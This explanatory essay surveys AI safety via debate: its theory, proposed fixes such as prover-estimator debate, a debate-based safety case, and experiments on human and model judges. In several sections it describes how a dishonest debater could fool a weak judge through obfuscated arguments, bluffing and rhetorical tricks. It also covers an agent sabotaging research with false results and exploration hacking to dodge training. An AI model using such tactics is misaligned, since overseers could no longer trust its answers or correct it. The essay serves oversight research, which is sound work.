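Suppose three members of the group want to lower the voting age and two oppose it because they think 16-year-olds are too dependent on their parents. The system might write, "Young people deserve a greater say in public life, and any change should come with better civic education." All five could endorse that, but it doesn't say whether they want to lower the voting age, which is what they were asked. A fairer statement would report the three-to-two split, give the minority's reason, and add that everyone supports civic education. It might well get lower ratings, because each member would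 have to approve a text containing an argument they reject.

The two aims often coincide. People dislike having their views misrepresented, and they can say so in the critique stage. The members' ratings of bias are also some evidence of fairness, although each member can better judge whether the statement is fair to them than whether it is fair to the others. The aims diverge when the easiest way to please everyone is to be vague, because rewarding a system for approval then trains it to be vague.

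Organisers could check for this by showing the finished statement to people who had not seen the original opinions and asking how the group had divided and why. People shown the vague statement about young people would have to guess.

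## The proposal to get honest answers by having AI systems debate

A system that learns to please a group may learn to be vague. More generally, training an AI system on human approval steers it towards good answers only if the people giving approval can tell which answers are good. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work the supervisor cannot check unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge and the model is then trained on the result.

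### The rules of the game

Both copies see the same question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. The judge's instructions might be no more than "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one copy gains what the other loses.

The two copies have no assigned sides and may give the same answer. A debater can win by exposing a single flaw and, unlike a policy debater, doesn't have to answer all of the opponent's other points.

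The debates matter mainly during training. Afterwards the model can answer without a debate, because a model trained against a capable opponent should give a first answer that would hold up in one. Irving and colleagues expected a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the debates, because having people judge them all would take too much time.

They also considered rewarding both copies whenever both were honest. But the trainers have no independent test of honesty, so the copies could earn the reward by agreeing on a lie. A copy has a reason to look for its opponent's lies only if it is rewarded for exposing them.

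### Following one lie to a single number

The proposal rests on the claim that, in such a game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are up to 100. The answer is 25, but one debater, Alice, says 26. Under the rules, she must say how many of the 26 are in each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, chooses which half to dispute.

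| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 up to 50, 11 above | 15 and 10 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 up to 75, 5 above | 6 and 4 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 up to 88, 3 above | 2 and 2 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 up to 94, 1 above | 1 and 1 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 up to 91, 0 above | 1 and 0 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 up to 90, and 91 itself | 1 and 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 times 13. Before that, the judge only has to check that her two parts add up to her total. Alice can choose where in the range to put the extra prime, but she can't avoid including it. If she had given the correct total of 25, Bob would have had no winning reply.

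Doubling the range adds only one step, so a debate about the primes up to a million would need about 20 steps.

Another of the paper's examples is a less clear-cut, everyday question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They have followed one line of argument to a fact about passports that the judge can look up, without comparing the beaches or the weather.

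### Why a weak judge might be enough

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can handle the class P, the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. If someone else proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle the class NP. For example, a judge can easily check that a finished school timetable has no clashes, even though finding such a timetable may be very hard.

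Debate lets Bob reply, so the judge accepts Alice's answer only if it survives whatever he says against it. Each further round allows harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go from a given position. An amateur cannot assess a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals play to the end and count the score.

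Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Real judges may hold on to their existing beliefs. Many questions also require weighing several kinds of evidence together, which is hard to do in a debate that follows only one line of argument. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying, because two honest debaters never encounter lies and might lose the ability to expose them, and then one of them could start lying again and win.

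In a toy test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to name its false digit beforehand, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer. Public commitment helped the honest side, much as it does in Hamblin's dialogue games.

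Each program had to reveal real pixels, but it could choose the ones that helped its case. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, 2019) models this kind of selective truth. Its debaters reveal true features of the world, one at a time, to a judge who can take in only a few. If a few features settle the question, the honest debater can show them. If the answer depends on more features than the debate has room for, a debater may do better by confusing the judge or stalling. Suppose the question is whether a company with 40 branches makes a profit, and each side can reveal the accounts of three. One side will show the three best branches and the other the three worst, so the judge will have little idea of the total.

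### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could count the primes in each half and see which total was wrong. Debates on physics problems showed what happens when a debater can't find the error this way. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges who knew less physics than the debaters. The researchers had already fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For instance, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning was convenient. Their fix was to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't tailor its answers to it.

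They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument, for a conclusion both sides knew to be false, in which neither side could find the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one half of her claim is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If he guesses, she splits that half again, and before long she is probably defending a true statement. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in practice, since a judge could learn that factors are hard to find. Judges of the physics arguments had no similar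 warning that the flaws would be hard to find.

They also give a general recipe. Alice picks a subclaim that is about 50% likely to be true even if her conclusion is false. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her conclusion. If the subclaim is false, the error is in the first statement; otherwise it is in the second. Anyone unsure about the subclaim can't tell which. She defends each statement in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and Bob has no reason to suspect any one more than the others.

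Bob honestly replies that the argument is wrong somewhere, but that any given step has less than a 0.1% chance of being the faulty one. His reply is calibrated, but it loses him the debate. The judge can't just believe such replies, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be sound.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope of reaching PSPACE had been too optimistic. Debaters with limited computing power can establish a conclusion only if its supporting argument is short enough to check in full, or robust enough to survive a few errors. This excludes much of what experts know. A physicist may be rightly 90% confident because of long experience with similar problems, yet unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check. Even if she is honest, the argument she gives in a debate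 may have little to do with her actual reasons.

### Letting the critic say how unsure he is

One response is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes protocols of this kind in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. For a large computer program, the debaters would have to explain every piece of the code.

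Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the shortcut by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for all of them together and no longer has to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

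Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten steps, all of which have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older game Bob had to choose a step to attack, and nine times out of ten he would choose a sound one. Now he can state that one of the ten is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice earns the difference between the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's estimate, counted in the direction she named. If the judge could check the steps directly and she said "too low" about one chosen at random, her average reward would be

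0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

Saying "too high" also gains Alice nothing on average, so she can't benefit from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can locate. Bob's calibrated answer now protects him, although the same answer lost him the older game.

A real debate takes longer, because the judge usually can't check a step directly. Alice breaks the chosen step into subclaims, Bob estimates those, and she earns a reward if she correctly predicts how his new estimates will conflict with his old one. A human judges only in the last round. The possible rewards grow each round, so if Bob misreports early, he loses more when he finally contradicts himself or the judge.

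Honest provers now face the difficulty. Suppose all ten of Alice's steps are true, but a dishonest Bob still insists that one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points wrong about each step, so Alice can gain very little by challenging him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ should be small.

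For the ten-step chain, ρ is 10, so a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the chain fails. Their contrasting example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study gives the claim at most a 4% chance of being wrong. An honest prover can count on an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With d = 3, this is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for a debate made up of ten-step chains, which is a very weak training signal.

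Without stability, an honest Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice from winning, but an honest Alice may lose, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true arguments. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one bad step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those with a proof-checking language such as Lean instead.

Their theorem also guarantees only good incentives on average, not a correct verdict on every question. It shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the method for constructing him uses the correct answers, which the trainers don't have, so ordinary training would have to find him another way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made a first attempt with small language models and found that neither role learned to play well, though they did not test obfuscated arguments. The July 2026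 version of the theory paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### What a safety case would have to show

Even a perfect debate protocol would be only part of an argument that an AI system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest for an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

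1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays within a set limit while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first claim fails if the agent engages in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. An agent might never use a good counterargument that it would rather people didn't know about. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. The second claim requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, judges who don't all make the same mistakes, and stability, for which they left the space for evidence blank. The fourth claim restricts the whole argument to settings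 where a few errors do little damage. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

Their sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so an agent that sincerely reports a mistaken result counts as dishonest. The definition suits their purpose, since a false research result can do harm even if the agent believed it. But a successful safety case of this kind would not show that the agent says what it believes or admits its doubts, because an agent that presents a lucky guess as certain would still count as honest.

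### What conceding costs

In the 2018 game, a debater who changes its answer loses. If Bob's case for Bali has beaten Alice's case for Alaska and she then says, "Wait, no… Hawaii!", the judge should decide for Bob, even if Hawaii is the best of the three. Irving and colleagues admit that the rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They justify it on the grounds that, by the end of training, a strong debater would have said Hawaii in the first place.

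The proposal lets debaters admit ignorance. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence, and win if Bob can't show otherwise. She has to argue for this claim, because if admitting ignorance won automatically, every debate would end that way.

Under a zero-sum rule, a debater that has made a mistake during training loses if it concedes, so a bluff with a 5% chance of working is better for it than telling the truth. Irving and colleagues saw the same pattern in Go, where a player who is behind starts risky fights. They suggested that judges could give graded scores, so that a debater would score lower if a reckless move made its position worse.

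In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed changing the payoffs so that conceding scores better than a dishonest defence. The judge reacts after every turn. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous argument gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, while a debater who concedes gets 0 for that turn.

In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the owner might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the first AI loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the health-conscious colleagues would barely touch the doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2, leaving both with −1.

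The second AI could falsely claim that the friend has an allergy. If the judge believed the claim, the second AI would gain a point at once, but it would lose 2 if the first AI then exposed the lie. The table shows the average result of lying, assuming the lie convinces the judge at first and the exchange ends after the reply.

| Chance that the opponent exposes the lie | Concede | Lie, if exposure costs 2 | Lie, if exposure costs 1 |
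|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, lying is never worse than conceding, but with a penalty of 2, conceding is better whenever the opponent is more likely than not to expose the lie. Points already lost don't affect this choice, so a debater who has lied once has no extra reason to keep lying.

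Demski points out a practical drawback of the scheme. Honest debaters concede as soon as they have nothing true to add, so their debates are very short and give the model little practice at catching lies.

Demski quotes Kovařík's argument that payoffs should stay zero-sum. In his example, a debater notices a serious flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but will keep quiet about it if the rules make both sides lose when the judge is confused.

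Rohin Shah, replying to Demski in the comments, found a similar fault in the new payoffs. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie. The second could gain 1 point by refuting it truthfully, but would lose 2 if the first answered with another convincing lie. If the first is more likely than not to do that, the second does better to concede and leave the opening lie unchallenged. The penalty that discourages lying then also discourages honest objections.

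Shah also thought the zero-sum game did not need this fix. If at least some honest arguments have no convincing false reply, an honest debater will eventually make one of them and win. No scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones if every argument, true or false, has a reply that would convince the judge. Demski's payoffs seemed to help only when debate already had serious problems.

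Shah and Demski also disagreed about factored cognition, the idea that people can check the answer to a hard question by breaking it into easier ones. Demski assumed that every bad argument has a good rebuttal. Shah argued that this implied a weak form of factored cognition, in which every correct answer has a tree of subquestions that a person could verify. Demski gave the counterexample of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The correct answer might be fish, but no argument, however long, could establish that now.

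At the end of their discussion, which had no judge or scoring, Demski conceded that the benefit of the new payoffs required "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall", and Shah conceded that Demski's assumption did not imply weak factored cognition after all.

Demski was left with the more modest hope that convincing false replies, even if they always exist, might be harder to find than true ones. A model in training would then discover honest play first and stay with it. Shah agreed that someone could make that argument, but Demski had come to doubt that anyone could be very confident in its assumptions about training.

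## Whether people and weaker models judge AI debates correctly

Irving and colleagues' proof assumed a judge who never makes a mistake, and Demski and Shah could not settle how often a false reply would convince a real judge. Researchers measure this by having existing language models debate and recording judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. These debaters argue competently, but nobody has trained them to win, so they have no practice at exploiting a judge.

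Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which an adviser argues for one answer with no opponent. They normally assign the adviser's answer at random, so it is wrong about half the time.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate did help in later experiments that hid the text from the judge. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models argue about science-fiction stories. Debate helped there too, and people judged more accurately than models did.

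Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak model judges on maths, coding and logic problems where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller than on tasks that hid information from the judge, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the early gains from debate came from retrieving evidence, not from better checking. Suppose a judge has to decide why a captain in a story turns his ship around. One debater says he feared a mutiny, and the other says he had run out of fuel. If only the debaters have the story, the second can give the judge decisive evidence by quoting the line about the empty tank. A judge with the story could have found that line unaided. In consultancy, a lone adviser who has to argue for mutiny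 will never quote it, which makes consultancy look especially bad.

Someone supervising an AI programmer can usually see the code but has difficulty knowing whether it works. Experiments that hide a story from the judge don't reproduce that difficulty well.

### People judging debates on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and hid no text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether humans had ever built planes that could reliably fly faster than sound, then chose between two narrower statements. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research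 and lost interest because the technology was not viable.

Participants in the main debate condition rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one copy pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other, which had not yet seen that argument, wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This reasoning is valid, but readers who remember Concorde can see that its premise is false.

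Recording the first answer shows whether a judge learned the truth from the debate or knew it already. Each person judged only one session.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence | 58 before, 68 after | 57 before, 73 after |

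The debate group's accuracy rose by 16 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). This probably overstates the improvement, because the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and part of the rise may be regression to the mean after an unlucky first score. Two other groups, 232 people in all, read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and they started at about 51%. With these groups included, accuracy among all 324 people rose from 48% to 59% after they read the debate, as 58 answers changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. This gain of about 10 points is smaller, but the evidence for it is stronger.

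Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Only the debate group improved significantly, but that does not establish a difference between the groups. With groups this small, chance could easily produce the gap between the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. The groups' changes in score differ by nearly 19 points, but the debate group's low starting score inflates that figure.

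Consultancy harmed calibration more obviously. People who talked to a lone adviser became much more confident but no more accurate. Those who read a debate also became more confident, but their accuracy rose more than their confidence did. This comparison is rough because judges rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" instead of giving a probability. High confidence after a debate was still informative, since 74% of the judges who rated theirs at 75 or more were right.

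Among people who began with the wrong general belief, debate raised accuracy on the narrower question from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. After the debate on the flight ban, for instance, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Of 89 people, 52 answered the new question correctly, where guessing would give 44 or 45. The corrected p-value is 1.0, so the experiment does not show transfer. The argument for transfer is that accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate group. But the uncertainty on that difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

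### Contested claims about COVID-19

People know more about the pandemic than about mirror-image molecules, and have more reason to care which answer is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with scientific sources to cite, and judges could ask questions.

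| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The overall 10-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant. This is better evidence that debate beats a lone adviser than Carro and colleagues provide, although the 896 sessions came from only 68 people and so are not independent observations.

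According to the abstract, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, against 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the difference for sceptics could be due to chance. Debate itself raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. The groups differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Perhaps people who generally trust scientific authority are easier to mislead with scientific citations.

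Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from only one adviser. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

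Both experiments show that an opponent limits the damage a wrong adviser can do. They provide less evidence on whether debate is needed when the adviser is usually right, because the consultant in both had to defend a false answer about half the time.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether panels judge better than individuals. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. They also weighted votes by confidence, so that one person with a confidence of 90 could outvote two with 40 and 45. With weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy for human judges.

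Weighted voting beat an ordinary majority by just two groups out of 72. The researchers also assembled the groups afterwards from existing answers, so this is a reanalysis of the same data, not a new experiment.

Most of the benefit is arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.59, roughly the accuracy of individuals after a debate, this gives 0.63. Voting magnifies any advantage the debate creates, but if p is below one half, it makes the group less accurate than an individual.

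Discussing the debates did not improve accuracy. Among groups of two to four people who talked in a chat room, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose by 5 points. Discussion with two language models, one assigned to each statement, raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, though the increase could be due to chance.

### Language models as judges

The 2018 proposal would leave most of the judging to models, so how accurately they judge matters too. Carro and colleagues had a range of models judge the same debates. Most of these models rank below the debater on benchmarks.

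| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

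Most of these judges were already accurate before the debates, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief, to bring their starting accuracy close to that of people. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one, though neither change is statistically significant. Overall accuracy rose significantly for both GPT-4o, by 7 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 10.

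The instructions asked model judges to answer authentically from an assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first half of those instructions. The people in the experiment held mistaken beliefs of their own and had no such instructions. The paper's title contrasts humans who correct themselves with models that do not, but the experiment compared people who lacked information with models that either already had it or were playing a role. Carro and colleagues themselves offer a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The hidden-text experiments also fit this explanation.

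Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result. Their model judges were 78.5% accurate with personas imitating human participants and 69.8% accurate without them, compared with 70.1% for people. It is hard to say why personas helped in this study when assigned beliefs mostly did not help in the other.

Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The loss came from panels in which most judges started out correct, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Expanding panels from three judges to seven did not reliably help. Discussion did improve accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven that mixed different models and demographic personas. In panels of seven identical models, correct judges in the minority gave up their answer more often than mistaken judges in the minority (16.5% against 8.6%), while in mixed panels they did so less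 often (11.1% against 27.8%). Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, it is unclear which made the difference.

### How much a single critic adds

Elasky and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether a weak model can tell if a stronger model's answer is right. The judge sees both the problem and the answer. A proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree, so neither has to argue for something it thinks is false. After two rounds of rebuttal, the judge declares the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison, "open consultancy", the proposer defends its own solution with no critic.

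They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all scores 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1. The scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an online write-up of the same work, which added mathematics. The stronger model in each pair is both proposer and critic.

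| Task, with stronger model and judge | Solution alone | Solution defended by its author | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
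| Maths, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first five rows as successes because full debate beat consultancy. The fifth is doubtful because, with gpt-oss on maths, a judge who saw only the solution did as well as one who read the whole debate. Debate beat consultancy there because hearing the author defend the solution made the judge less accurate. In the first four rows, debate beat both consultancy and showing the judge only the solution, although a simpler judge prompt cut debate's lead with Qwen on code from 14 points to 7.

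On code and logic, debate helped where the critic was better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution. How the judge used the criticism also mattered. If a critic names an input that crashes the program, for example, the judge can work through that input, but the gpt-oss judge on code tended to summarise the objection instead. It had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Its critic was also no better at classifying solutions than the judge, so five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the critic's ability from that of how the judge used the criticism.

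Even the successful judges may have deferred to the critic more than this suggests. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (how many cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics err more on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is often "just rubber stamping".

In the successful pairings on code and logic, the critic's first message produced the whole gain. With or without the rebuttals, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. For grading answers alone, this is a reason to use just one critique. It is only weak evidence against the theory behind debate, in which each further round lets a weak judge settle harder questions, because these tasks hardly test that idea. Exposing the error in the prime-counting game took several rounds, whereas a single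 counterexample is often enough here. The debaters also could not change position, so no rebuttal could concede that the opponent was right, which is the most informative thing a debater might say. Rebuttals may also matter more with weaker judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that an extra turn during training helped most when the judge was weak.

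One reader of the online write-up, named only as Julian, doubted that this was debate, calling it "just a scaffolded grader", because the critic may agree with the proposer. Julian accepted that open consultancy is in some ways more realistic, but held that research on oversight should test advisers who are trying to win with a false answer. I think both baselines are worth having. Open consultancy shows whether a critic improves on an adviser who means well. An assigned adviser shows what happens when the adviser might not mean well. That is the case that worries people about advanced AI, and results from open consultancy can't settle it.

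Julian also suspected that the scoring put consultancy at a disadvantage. Consultancy encourages judges to approve solutions, and a judge who approves nearly all of them gets a worse macro-F1 than one who approves about half, even if both are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy, which rose by 11 points in both logic pairings, 8 for the stronger Qwen pair on code, and on maths 5 for gpt-oss and 2.5 for Qwen. The gains are therefore not just a product of the scoring, though they are small on maths. Another reader noted that the critic and judge always came from the same family of models and might share blind spots. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test mixed pairs.

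### Mistakes that judges share

Shared blind spots matter more than ordinary carelessness because adding judges does not remove them. Seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, and err independently, produce a correct majority 71% of the time. If all seven make the same error, the panel is no better than one of them. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right. In a 2026 paper on the problem, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues took up that proposal, and their results with mixed panels give it some preliminary support. But their debaters defended fixed statements. A debater free to choose its claims could look for ones that judges get wrong, so judges' accuracy on an average question may be a poor guide to their accuracy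 in the worst case.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and limited attention among the bottlenecks in human supervision. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the question of how to design evaluations that keep such flaws out of training signals.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tried to trigger some of the judges' cognitive biases. They had models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories that the judges had not read. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that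 used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

No single trick had a statistically significant effect. The largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, was for length, but the longer speeches also contained an additional reason, so judges may have been responding to that instead. The researchers also kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect.

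Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues read this as a large effect of speaking order. However, each story used only one speaking order, with that side first in two stories and second in the other two. The same difference would appear if the stories where it spoke first were easier to solve.

Judges' accuracy averaged only about 52%, close to guessing, although the debaters had a hidden text to draw on. The cases were hard because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspects whom readers most often accused. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Only 30% of judges correctly spotted which side was using a trick, and those who did were less likely to side with it.

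## What AI debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning

Rhetorical tricks matter more when a debater can learn through practice which ones work, as it can in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. When a judge sets the score, the model can raise it by being right more often or by exploiting the judge's errors, and both earn the same reward.

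### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

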